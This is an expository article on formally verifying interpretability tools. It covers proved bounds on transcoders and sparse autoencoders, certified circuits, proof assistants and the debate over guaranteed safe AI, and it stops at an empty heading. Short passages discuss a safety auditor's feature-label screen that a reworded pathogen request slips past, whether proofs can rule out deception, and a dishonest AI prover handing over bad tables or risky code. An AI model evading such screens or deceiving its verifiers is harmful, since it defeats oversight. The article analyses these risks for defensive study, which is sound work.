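Ladner and Althoff took up a narrower problem in September 2026. They left the model's performance aside and bounded how far a replacement network's output can be from what it replaces when someone rewords a sentence. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set H of inputs if

|MLP(h)ⱼ − TC(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for every input h in H and every output position j.

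For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between the model's state and its reconstruction. A smaller δ means a more faithful replacement.

Ladner and Althoff built the set H by rewording sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence, they chose a word with many meanings, replaced earlier words with synonyms, and recorded GPT-2's state at the chosen word for every version. H is the smallest box that contains all these states, with one dimension for each of the 768 numbers in a state. Like the relaxed inputs in the Max-of-K proofs, most points in the box don't come from any real sentence, but a bound that holds for the whole box holds for all the recorded rewordings.

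To bound the gap over infinitely many points, they used reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. Multiplying by a matrix is simple because the method can transform the whole set at once. At a nonlinear step, it encloses the curve between two parallel lines. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input x is between −1 and 2, its output is always between ⅔x and ⅔x + ⅔. The method then replaces the neuron's output with ⅔x plus an error of at most ⅔, and the errors from all the neurons add up.

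The verifier runs the MLP layer and the transcoder side by side and subtracts their outputs before taking the worst case. If both respond to a change in the input in nearly the same way, most of that response cancels, and the bound can be small even though each output varies a lot. Ladner and Althoff also searched each box for the point with the largest gap. The true δ lies between the largest gap they found and the smallest upper bound they could prove. Checking one sentence at one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

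### Gaps that grow with depth

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved gap for the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own state changes when the sentence is reworded. The gap grew toward the later layers, to a size that Ladner and Althoff think arguably rules out meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds alone can't explain this growth, since the largest gaps found by search grew too.

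The gap also widened with depth in four newer models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters, though the bounds there were less tight. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, substituting a single synonym gave a median gap between 0.055 and 0.225. Having a language model rephrase the whole sentence gave a median gap between 0.19 and 1.9. The autoencoder for this model keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. For rephrased sentences, there were almost no features for which the verifier could determine whether they would be among the 32.

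Ladner and Althoff believe these are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) had proposed a certification framework for sparse autoencoders three months earlier. The framework replaces the model's real state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers as usual, so the comparison can include the model's predictions.

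That difference matters because a smaller gap in the activations doesn't always bring the predictions closer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a simpler replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, made by keeping only some of the original neurons and adding a trained linear correction. This replacement matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a substantially higher reconstruction error. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore doesn't affect the model's behavior, and a large δ may exaggerate how misleading a replacement is.

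### Training for a smaller proved gap

Standard training optimizes a replacement network only for accuracy on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff continued training GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an added penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. The median proved gap fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with about 14 active features per input instead of 74, but it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately.

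The gap is still large. After this training, the median proved bound was about 50, and the bound exceeded 870 for a quarter of the sentences. By comparison, the widest side of a typical box extended only about 0.7 in each direction from its center. The training helps only when the inputs vary enough. In boxes that extended 0.01 in every direction, it raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

The same calculations show which features are certain to stay in the top 20 after a rewording. The verifier computes the lowest and highest strength each feature can have within the box. A feature in the original top 20 is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest strength. For the layer-6 autoencoder, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, even after the new training.

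This instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2's predictions changed on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful description of the model should change when its predictions do. Stable features are not evidence of faithfulness either. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case in which a replacement network shows the same harmless features for every input, so it would pass any stability test but reveal nothing about the model.

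Their results are a different kind of guarantee from a compact proof. Each one covers a single layer and the box around a single sentence, so even a very small δ wouldn't bound how often GPT-2 predicts the right token, on those sentences or on text in general. A small δ also wouldn't show that the labels are right or the features complete. If no feature represents some dangerous concept, an auditor who relies on the features will miss it.

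### Chaining the layers together

To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block (an attention layer and the MLP layer after it) separately and then linking the results. The first block starts from a box that contains all the synonym versions of a sentence. For each block, the verifier computes a set that contains every possible output, and this set must fit inside the box already verified for the next block. If every set fits and the proved gap is small in every block, the replacement networks are faithful throughout the model for that sentence and its synonym versions.

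The sets that a verifier has to allow for don't yet fit inside the boxes at each layer, which come from states that Ladner and Althoff recorded while running the model. At layer 6, the one they examined most closely, the box is about five times too small. They suggest using more computation to get tighter output sets, enlarging the next box, or retraining parts of the language model to make it less sensitive to rewording.

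Enlarging the boxes would greatly weaken the guarantee, because the proved gap grows much faster than the box. Ladner and Althoff also tested boxes that extend equally far in every direction. When they increased that distance from 0.1 to 0.5, the median bound for specially trained autoencoders rose from 95 to about 18,000. The boxes around real paraphrases have a different shape, so these figures don't apply directly to them, but they suggest that making those boxes five times wider could loosen the bound by far more than a factor of five. Ladner and Althoff consider retraining the model more realistic. As with Gross's proposal to fine-tune away structureless noise, the guarantee would then apply to the retrained model, not the original.

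## What can automated solvers certify about circuits inside a model?

Ladner and Althoff bounded the gap between GPT-2's layers and their replacements with tools from neural network verification, an older field whose methods can prove things about a network without anyone having to understand it first. The user specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program then searches for a proof that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition, or for an input that doesn't. In 2026, researchers also used such programs to check claims about circuits, the parts of a network that, according to an interpretation, produce a particular behavior.

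### Proofs around a single input

A typical question is whether an image classifier that labels a photo correctly will still give the same label if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of the full range. The verifier treats brightness as continuous, so there are infinitely many altered photos and it can't test them one by one.

Interval methods compute lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. They are fast, but they ignore how the values depend on one another. For example, suppose a circuit computes ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x/2 is at least −1/2, so intervals prove only that the result is at least −1/2. An exact solver splits the ReLU into two cases. If x is negative, the result is −x/2, and otherwise it is x/2, so it is never below 0. Splitting every neuron whose input could be positive or negative soon takes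 too long, so the leading tools compute bounds first and split neurons only if the bounds don't settle the question.

Developers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of test problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The largest network the tools had to attempt was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though in some of the problems about it only one pixel could vary. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem.

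Transformers are harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition's dedicated benchmark had about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly. The networks for the one language task, sentence classification, had about 4,000 parameters.

### Local and global claims

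For a network M and an input x, a local robustness theorem has the form

label(M(z)) = label(M(x)) for every z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i.

This guarantee allows no exceptions within the region, whereas a 95% accuracy bound on a Max-of-K network allows hundreds of thousands of wrong answers. But for a 28-by-28 image with brightness from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the region contains only about one part in 10¹³³² of all possible images. Most of those images are noise, but two photos of the same digit also usually differ by far more than 0.01 in many pixels. Certificates for ten thousand test photos would each cover only the region around one photo, so together they wouldn't prove a bound on accuracy for new photos.

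Text doesn't allow small changes of this kind because tokens are discrete. A verifier for a language model therefore has to work with either continuous regions around the model's internal states, as Ladner and Althoff did, or an explicit list of prompts.

### Circuits that provably match the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied local verification to circuits. Let C be the circuit, which is the original network M with every component outside the circuit set to zero. Their first guarantee is

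|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where Z consists of small boxes around three test images of the same class. For classifiers, C(z) and M(z) are the logits of the correct class. The theorem concerns the original, unaltered network, but only near those three images.

To check the guarantee, the method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, to determine whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and tries deleting one component at a time, keeping a deletion only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

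The sampling-based baseline runs the same search but compares the outputs only on the three images themselves. It takes less than a second. Hadad and colleagues then ran the verifier on the resulting circuits to see how many met the guarantee anyway:

| Task | Components in the network | Baseline circuit size | Baseline circuits that meet the guarantee | Proved circuit size | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
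| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits per task. The percentages exclude a few cases where the verifier timed out.

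Agreement on three images is poor evidence of agreement on nearby images. But the baseline is weak because it never tests an altered image. A search that looked for harmful alterations might find circuits that are nearly as robust in much less time. The results also depend on the choice of δ, which was 2 logits for digits and photos and 5 for traffic signs. A bound on one logit doesn't ensure that the circuit and the network choose the same class. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the digit circuits to keep the correct class well ahead of the runner-up, 73% of the baseline circuits passed.

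Larger regions make the circuits less informative. With ε = 0.05 instead of 0.01, the proved digit circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A circuit can pass by including nearly the whole network, as it can with causal scrubbing.

Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee lets the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that they would take on some image in a surrounding region, instead of arbitrarily setting them to zero. The three images stay fixed, and the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's for every such combination. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average values met this guarantee, depending on the task. For CIFAR-10, the circuits found by a search that ensured the guarantee kept 66 of 72 filters and took 90 minutes each to find.

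Hadad and colleagues also prove results about when a circuit is as small as possible. Deleting components one at a time can miss pairs that cancel. Suppose three neurons contribute ReLU(x), −ReLU(x) and x. For positive x, deleting any one of them changes the sum, but deleting the first two together does not. The paper proves that the one-at-a-time search can't miss such combinations if adding components never breaks the guarantee. It shows that this condition holds when both guarantees are combined, provided that the values different components take on different images can also occur together on a single image. That assumption is demanding because one image normally determines all the values at once.

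A certified circuit identifies which components are sufficient near certain inputs, but not what algorithm they carry out. The time needed to certify a circuit also measures something different from the length of a compact proof, because it is spent on an automatic search that needs no interpretation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) discusses this work alongside the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues and notes that both currently work only on small models.

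### Checking a circuit against a program

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, starts from a claim about the algorithm. The main task is to close a quotation in text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. A short reference program P specifies the right choice, and a solver checks four properties of a circuit C over a fixed set of inputs D:

- Equivalence: C makes the same choice as P on every input in D.
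- Invariance: changing text that is irrelevant to the task doesn't change the choice.
- Necessity: for every connection in C, there is an input in D on which deleting that connection changes the choice.
- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal state changes by up to ε.

These properties depend only on the logits of the two closing marks, so the circuit could give an unrelated token a higher logit than both without violating any of them.

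Somani checks these properties, or in one case only equivalence, in three settings:

| Setting | What the solver analyzes | Inputs covered | Relation to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The circuit itself | All 128 inputs for each of two tasks | Circuit with its trained weights, from a model of about 8,000 parameters built for verification |
| External abstraction | A small ReLU network trained to imitate the circuit | A bounded set of simplified inputs | Circuit unaltered, but the proof concerns the imitation |
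| Program heads | A circuit whose attention follows a written program | 1,280 prompts at the scale of GPT-2 | Altered model |

In the direct setting, all four properties held for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. The external abstraction is useful for refuting explanations. One proposed program for closing quotes matched every example Somani used to fit it, but the solver found a three-token input on which the program chose a double quote and the circuit chose a single quote. A proposed program for brackets passed the same kind of check.

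### The three-edge circuit

Somani first tried to find an exact circuit in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 by deleting connections. The best circuit for the quote task had 17 connections and got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For choosing the right closing bracket, which requires much the same algorithm, a circuit got all 512 right only by keeping all 144 attention heads. Encoding the model's ordinary attention for a solver was also impractical, because attention multiplies one unknown quantity by another.

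Somani therefore changed the model, starting from one trained with piecewise-linear activation functions and a version of softmax that gives many positions exactly zero attention. Somani then removed its normalization layers and replaced two attention heads with programs that compute where to attend from the tokens and their positions. Further training could change only the weights that carry information through those two heads, so it couldn't create a new route around the programs.

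One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the token representations to the first MLP layer, from there to the remaining program head, and from that head to the logits. The equivalence theorem is

choice(C, x) = P(x) for all 1,280 prompts x in D.

The other three properties hold on the same prompts. For each connection, there are 640 prompts on which deleting it changes the choice.

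The robustness bound has a simple exact form because no normalization comes between the final state and the logits. Let m be the right mark's lead over the wrong one, and let uᵢ be the difference between their output weights for coordinate i. Changing every coordinate by at most ε lowers the lead by at most ε · Σ|uᵢ|, so the choice is safe as long as

ε < m / Σ|uᵢ|.

The smallest such limit over the 1,280 prompts is about 0.015. These limits apply to changes in the circuit's final state, after nearly all the computation, not to changes in the prompt.

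The complete check took 67 seconds, and the solver did no measurable searching. The verifier checks the 1,280 prompts one at a time in exact arithmetic, so the equivalence result amounts to a brute-force proof over a short list. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all the prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the program's. The necessity and robustness results add information, but none of the results extend to prompts outside the list, where Somani reports a counterexample. Somani used the same prompts to choose the programs, adjust the weights and verify the circuit.

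The altered model can also close quotes without the circuit. With both program heads removed, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The original model had this backup route too, so the theorem doesn't explain how GPT-2, or even Somani's model before the changes, normally does the task.

### What verifiable designs cost

Somani's changes only modestly reduced the model's general ability. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), was about 23.0 for an ordinary model trained the same way. It was 24.5 with the new attention and activation functions, 24.7 without normalization, and 25.6 after the program heads. Each change made the model easier to analyze, but the verified circuit covers only one narrow task.

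Training can also make the whole model simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One circuit for closing quotes has 9 connections and broadly resembles Somani's. An early layer detects the quotation mark and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

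Sparse weights should help with proofs because there are fewer small errors to add up. If each neuron took input from four others instead of 1,000, the worst-case error for a chain of four matrices with random signs would be about 8 times the typical error instead of 32,000 times. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with ablation and did not try to prove bounds. They write that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

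The researchers used one circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. To decide how many brackets to close, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the complete model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A certificate for a fixed set of short lists could have been correct without revealing this weakness.

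Making weights sparse reduces capability much more than Somani's changes do. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They suggest instead studying sparse models to learn which patterns to look for in ordinary models, or training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important kind of task, such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

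### Who proved what first

Two papers had already reported guarantees for circuits in models of GPT-2's size when Ladner and Althoff called their September 2026 bounds the first formal guarantees for interpreting large language models. Ladner and Althoff credited Hadad and colleagues with separate, earlier guarantees for vision models.

Somani's theorem applies to an altered model, whereas *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses the unaltered GPT-2 Small and several vision models. Its guarantee concerns the search for a circuit, which can give a different result when a few of the examples that define the task are swapped. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if it appears in a large enough share of the resulting circuits.

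Suppose each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset. Any five examples are then all absent from about 59% of the subsets (0.9⁵), so changing those five can affect at most 41% of the searches. A component that appears in more than 95% of the circuits will still appear in a majority after the change. The method estimates these shares from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty. As with the stable features of a replacement network, this stability doesn't show that the circuit matches the model.

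Ladner and Althoff's claim to be first is therefore too broad, but theirs is the first of these papers to prove worst-case bounds on how closely an interpretability tool reproduces part of an unaltered language model.

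## What must still be trusted when a proof checks?

Anyone who relies on a compact proof must also trust the program that computed the bound, the written argument that this program is sound, and the arithmetic of the computer that ran it. They must also trust whoever chose the property to prove. That choice is easy for Max-of-K, because everyone agrees on what the largest of four numbers is, but for a property such as honesty, choosing what to prove may be harder than the proof itself.

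### What a computer has checked

A proof assistant is a programming language for proofs. People write the steps of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, so a reader only has to trust the kernel and understand the statement of the theorem. Two widely used proof assistants are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

In March 2025, the compact proofs still did not meet this standard because their verifiers were written in PyTorch and their arguments on paper. Gross said in an AXRP interview that month that someone could write both parts in a proof assistant.

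For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues prove a chain of theorems on paper, ending with the theorem that a procedure written in pseudocode never counts more sequences than the network gets right. The published bounds come from a PyTorch program, so a reader also has to trust that the program matches the pseudocode. If the program skipped one candidate number in a loop, a reader couldn't tell from the bound it produced.

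For inputs of four numbers, brute force gives the true accuracy, so a lower bound above it would expose a mistake. But a faulty verifier that returned 95% for a network with 99.9% accuracy would pass this test. For inputs of twenty numbers, the bound can only be compared with a sampled estimate. Gross and colleagues' submission history lists fourteen versions of the paper between June and December 2024. Whenever a revision changes a verifier or its argument, someone has to check by hand that the two still match, whereas a proof assistant would recheck them automatically.

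Some later theorems about transformers do have complete machine-checked proofs. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses Lean to check results about what a single attention layer can compute from true-or-false inputs. One result gives a lower limit on the number of attention heads a function requires, and another shows that the true number can be higher than this limit. These theorems concern the architecture and hold for any weights, whereas a compact proof has to establish something about one particular set of trained weights.

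### The network in the theorem and the network that runs

A guarantee can also fail, even when the verifier's result is correct, because it describes a slightly different network from the one in use. Engineers usually train a network in one program and convert it to another format for the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that this conversion can go wrong without any visible error. Some export tools record only the operations used in one run, so they can miss a branch that other inputs would trigger. Two programs may also use different rules for which tokens attention ignores.

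TorchLean avoids the conversion by defining the network inside Lean. The same definition can run on exact real numbers for proofs, on rounded numbers for everyday use, or on intervals for computing bounds. The size of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layer sizes don't match. Outside verifiers can still supply certificates, but Lean checks them against the same definition of the network.

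The compact proofs need no export step, since the verifier reads the weights in the library that trained them, but the formula for the network is a similar weak point. The cubic verifier multiplies out tables for the three paths and adds up their contributions rather than running the network itself, so a missing scaling factor in the attention scores would give a bound for a different network.

TorchLean could be a natural place to write a compact proof, because the verifier and its soundness argument could share one definition of the network. George and colleagues built it with more general methods in mind, such as interval bounds. It also leaves some things unverified, including the fast routines that run on graphics processors, which George and colleagues label as outside Lean.

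### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The soundness arguments are about real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The Max-of-K networks use the 32-bit format, which has about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. The four-number task has exactly that many sequences, so a program that counted correct answers one at a time in this format could still reach the total. With five numbers, the count could not go past 1/64 of the total.

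Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Compact proofs rearrange the network's arithmetic, which would leave the logits unchanged with real numbers but can change them slightly with rounding. The brute-force proof largely avoids this problem because its verifier runs the network itself.

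Gross and colleagues set out what would close the gap. Let b be the bound that the verifier returned in floating-point arithmetic, and C the bound it would have returned with real numbers. Let S be the network's score with real numbers, and S′ its score on an actual computer. One then has to prove two limits,

|C − b| < ε and |S − S′| < ε′.

The soundness argument already gives S ≥ C. Putting these together,

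S′ > S − ε′ ≥ C − ε′ > b − ε − ε′.

The guarantee for the network people actually run is therefore b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues leave finding the two error terms to future work, though they expect existing methods to suffice.

Neither term is necessarily small, because accuracy changes in jumps. A rounding error of a millionth of a logit makes no difference if the right answer leads by 5, but it can change the answer if two logits are almost tied. In the verifier, one such error can affect many sequences at once. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last number is 20, and the verifier tests 50 candidates for two free positions. If rounding turns one failure into a pass, the count rises from 3 × 49² = 7,203 to 3 × 50² = 7,500. The extra 297 sequences are about 0.002% of the total. A verifier could prevent this by counting a case only if the lead exceeds a proved limit on the rounding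 error. Most leads in these networks are several logits, so this should hardly change the bound.

The gap is more worrying if someone chooses the weights or inputs to exploit it. George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that used numerical error to refute claims that a network was robust. They also cite a 2025 argument by Szász and colleagues that a method can be sound for real numbers but not for the deployed network.

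### When is length a fair measure?

In his February 2024 slides, Gross proposed finding the shortest proof "in any formal system". The paper allows only systems where a proof's length tracks the time needed to check it, because length is not a fair measure otherwise. Standard set theory and the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL meet this condition, but Martin-Löf type theory does not, and Lean and Rocq are both built on relatives of it.

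In those systems, the checker can do calculations itself. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 can be the single word "reflexivity", and the checker then works out both sides and compares them. The claim that the brute-force program returns a certain number could have the same one-word proof, but the checker would then have to carry out all 140 trillion operations. The brute-force proof would be among the shortest possible if its length were measured by its text, so Gross and colleagues would count the checker's steps instead.

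Timing a real proof assistant would introduce a different distortion. Gross, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the performance of proof assistants, told Filan that checking time can grow much faster than the program under study. It may depend on details such as how many assumptions the assistant is tracking. In one projection from the thesis, a check would have taken more than 4,000 millennia. Gross attributes nearly all of this slowness to the software. He estimates that at most two performance engineers have worked on Coq in its roughly 40 years.

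Gross and colleagues calculate the published proof lengths by running the verifier's code on "phantom tensors", which record the shape of each array but not its contents, and adding up the operations that real arrays would need. This avoids both problems because the lengths don't depend on a written formal proof or a measured running time. The method is reasonable for comparing proofs about the same network, but a complete formal proof might be longer by a large factor. If that factor is about the same for every arithmetic operation, the comparisons still hold.

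### The theorem is about the score

Gross and colleagues prove a bound on how often the network's output is the largest number in the sequence. The bound would also hold for a network that found the largest number in some other way. The theorem is therefore weaker than their claim that they "formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm", which they make to contrast their work with earlier interpretability research.

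The verifier also establishes some facts about the mechanism. For example, a low-rank proof includes a limit on how far the table of attention scores is from a rank-one table. "The network attends to larger numbers and copies them" is a person's summary of such facts, and the proof supports it only indirectly, by being short and having a tight bound.

The difference matters when people act on the summary. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a safety auditor who screens requests by reading the labels of a replacement network's active features. The auditor blocks a request about growing a pathogen culture because the labels concern pathogens. After a small change of wording, the strongest features have labels about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. A certified limit on the replacement's numerical error would not cover these labels.

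### Giving rare and hostile inputs more weight

The Max-of-K theorem treats all sequences as equally likely. Real users don't choose their inputs this way, and an attacker would look for inputs that cause failures. Gross and colleagues can allow for this by changing only the weights the verifier uses to average its bounds for separate groups of inputs.

The bound can fall a long way when the input distribution changes. The sub-cubic proof doesn't examine close calls, the roughly 7% of sequences in which a smaller number is too near the largest. Suppose it guarantees 90% accuracy (an invented figure) on the other 93%. If all sequences are equally likely, the overall bound is about 84%. If 80% of the inputs were close calls, the bound would drop to 18%, and if an attacker sent only close calls, it would be zero. The network might still answer nearly all of the close calls correctly.

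In other cases the network itself is less accurate. Gross said in the AXRP interview that the Max-of-K networks tend to do badly when even the largest number is very small. Random training sequences rarely look like this, so the network had few examples to learn from. A better proof could not raise the bound above the network's true accuracy on such inputs. For the close calls, a longer proof that divides them into more cases could help.

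Even if nobody knows what inputs to expect, the group bounds give a guarantee for any mixture of valid sequences. The guarantee for the worst mixture is the lowest group bound, so it is vacuous if any group has a bound of zero.

The scoring function can also be changed from accuracy to loss, which depends on how confident the network is. Gross and colleagues explain that the same leads can be used to bound the loss. The brute-force and cubic proofs need little adjustment, but the sub-cubic proof would need an extra argument for the close calls, because the loss on a wrong answer has no upper limit. When bounding accuracy, the verifier can leave a group of inputs unproven and lower the bound by no more than that group's share of the total, whereas bounding the loss requires proving some limit for every group.

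### Stating the property

All of this assumes that someone can write the property as a formula. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, a human expert confirms that each formal Lean statement about attention matches the English claim. Lean's kernel can't do this, since it would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The expert's task is manageable because the English claims are already mathematical, whereas a claim like "the model does not deceive its users" has no agreed definition to compare a formula with.

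Filan raised this problem in the AXRP interview, and Gross thought it was a much smaller problem than getting the proofs. He suggested starting with a crude proxy for safety. To show that a model never gives instructions for making a bomb, for example, one could feed it random sequences up to a certain length and have a second model classify each output as dangerous or not. The theorem would be that the second model never classifies an output as dangerous.

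This proposal has two weak points. The first is that it averages over random sequences, almost all of which are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so a model could fail on every prompt that anyone will ever type and still have an average failure rate of practically zero. The theorem would have to allow no exceptions, which is much harder to prove than an average. The other weak point is the second model, which may label an unsafe output as safe.

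Gross accepts that the judge would be unreliable, but he expects people to benefit from reading the proof. If it is short enough, they can use it to identify the parts of the model that do most to make outputs look safe, then examine whether those parts also make them safe. The proof would again serve more as a tool for understanding than as a guarantee. This approach depends on getting a very compact proof about a very capable model. Filan said this assumption was so powerful that it made him more pessimistic about the whole approach, and Gross said the pessimism was warranted.

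Proving a narrow property can sometimes rule out a wide range of failures. Gross gave the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out all such attacks. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out. It is hard to think of a similar property for deception, because a deceptive answer can be word for word the same as an honest one, whereas unwanted printing is easy to define and detect.

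### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base AI safety on formal guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They expected AI-driven formal verification and mechanistic interpretability to make this feasible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and many coauthors, describes a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. This community has shown interest in compact proofs, and Louis Jaburi presented the work of Gross and colleagues in its seminar series.

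In that framework's terms, the Max-of-K study supplies a verifier and a very simple specification. It doesn't need the model of the world that a safety guarantee about effects on people would need, because its theorem is only about which number the network returns for each sequence.

Most of the critics' doubts are about that part. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof can only be about a mathematical model, and that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model accurately. Proving that a new drug harms nobody, for instance, would require a model of the human body that predicts the drug's effects on every patient, along with measurements of each patient. An error in the model would undermine the guarantee even if every step of the proof were correct.

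Dalrymple and his coauthors' definition already allows for part of this objection, since they claim safety only relative to the model of the world. People still disagree about how good such models can become, and the answer probably varies by field. The examples in George and colleagues' TorchLean include control problems, for which engineers often have reliable equations of motion, but nobody has comparable equations for how a conversation changes a person's beliefs.

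Filan observed that the 2024 framework is ambiguous about whether to prove things about the AI system itself or about what it produces, such as software. Gross strongly prefers the second. Instead of using a general language model in the critical parts of a high-stakes system, he would have it write a much smaller program that does the job and is easier to verify. This avoids proofs about billions of weights, and people have long experience in specifying what ordinary software should do.

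Filan was not sure that such a program would always be possible. Airliners still have pilots and airports still have controllers, he said, apparently because people do some of this work better than any program anyone could write and verify. So the best system for a task may be too messy to prove things about. Gross accepted that this might happen. If it did, he would fine-tune and simplify the messy system, learn how it works, and have an AI system write a new version that uses the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

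Gross does not expect compact proofs with useful bounds for language models that companies deploy without altering them to fit what researchers understand about them. At most, he foresees a proof that runs the model on every input and saves a little work by combining almost identical cases. He sees a better chance where the stakes are high enough that developers will accept the extra cost of altering the model.

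## Could an AI write these proofs and stay narrow enough to run safely?

Proofs about small networks already took people a lot of work, so AI systems would probably have to write the proofs about larger ones. This raises a safety problem, because an AI system that can explain how other AI systems work may be capable of much else. Its operators would want to keep it narrow, either by building a system that is good at little besides proofs or by giving a more general system only proofs to write.

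### The case for yes

Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs, so a sound verifier returns a valid bound even if the AI that wrote the proof is dishonest. The AI needs only the network's weights, a computer to test ideas on, and a dataset if the theorem is about real text. It can propose an interpretation, see what bound it gives, and propose a better interpretation without internet access or contact with anyone.

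AI-written labels for neurons are much harder to grade than proofs. Suppose an AI system labels a neuron "words about illness". Another model can use the label to predict when the neuron will be active, but accurate predictions on the test texts may not carry over to other texts, and they are weak evidence of what the neuron contributes to the rest of the network.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that an AI can do related work in isolation. For *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, how many attention heads a transformer needs to compute a given function. The model ran on a virtual machine with no network access and could write only to its project folder and temporary folders. It derived most of the paper's theorems in about nine and a half hours, with no human input after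 the first prompt. The researchers then asked for a Lean version, which took another 22 minutes. The log of the main run contains no request for wider access. However, the model did not have to work out what a particular trained network does.

### Handing over numbers or handing over code

The danger from a dishonest author depends on what it hands over. An AI that supplied interpretations to the group-operation verifier would hand over only a table of numbers. The verifier just does arithmetic with the table, so a bad table can lower the bound but do no other harm.

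This arrangement works only for mechanisms that someone already understands. To cover the group-operation networks that didn't fit the explanation, an AI system would have to design a new verifier and prove it sound, which means it would have to output programs.

Programs are riskier to accept. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes checking an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic had asked him to look at. He put its 13 million lines in a sandbox before compiling them, because such code could in theory delete all his files. He then ran out of memory, and could finish only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people could repeat that check, whereas the cubic Max-of-K verifier runs in under two minutes even for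 twenty numbers.

### What to reward

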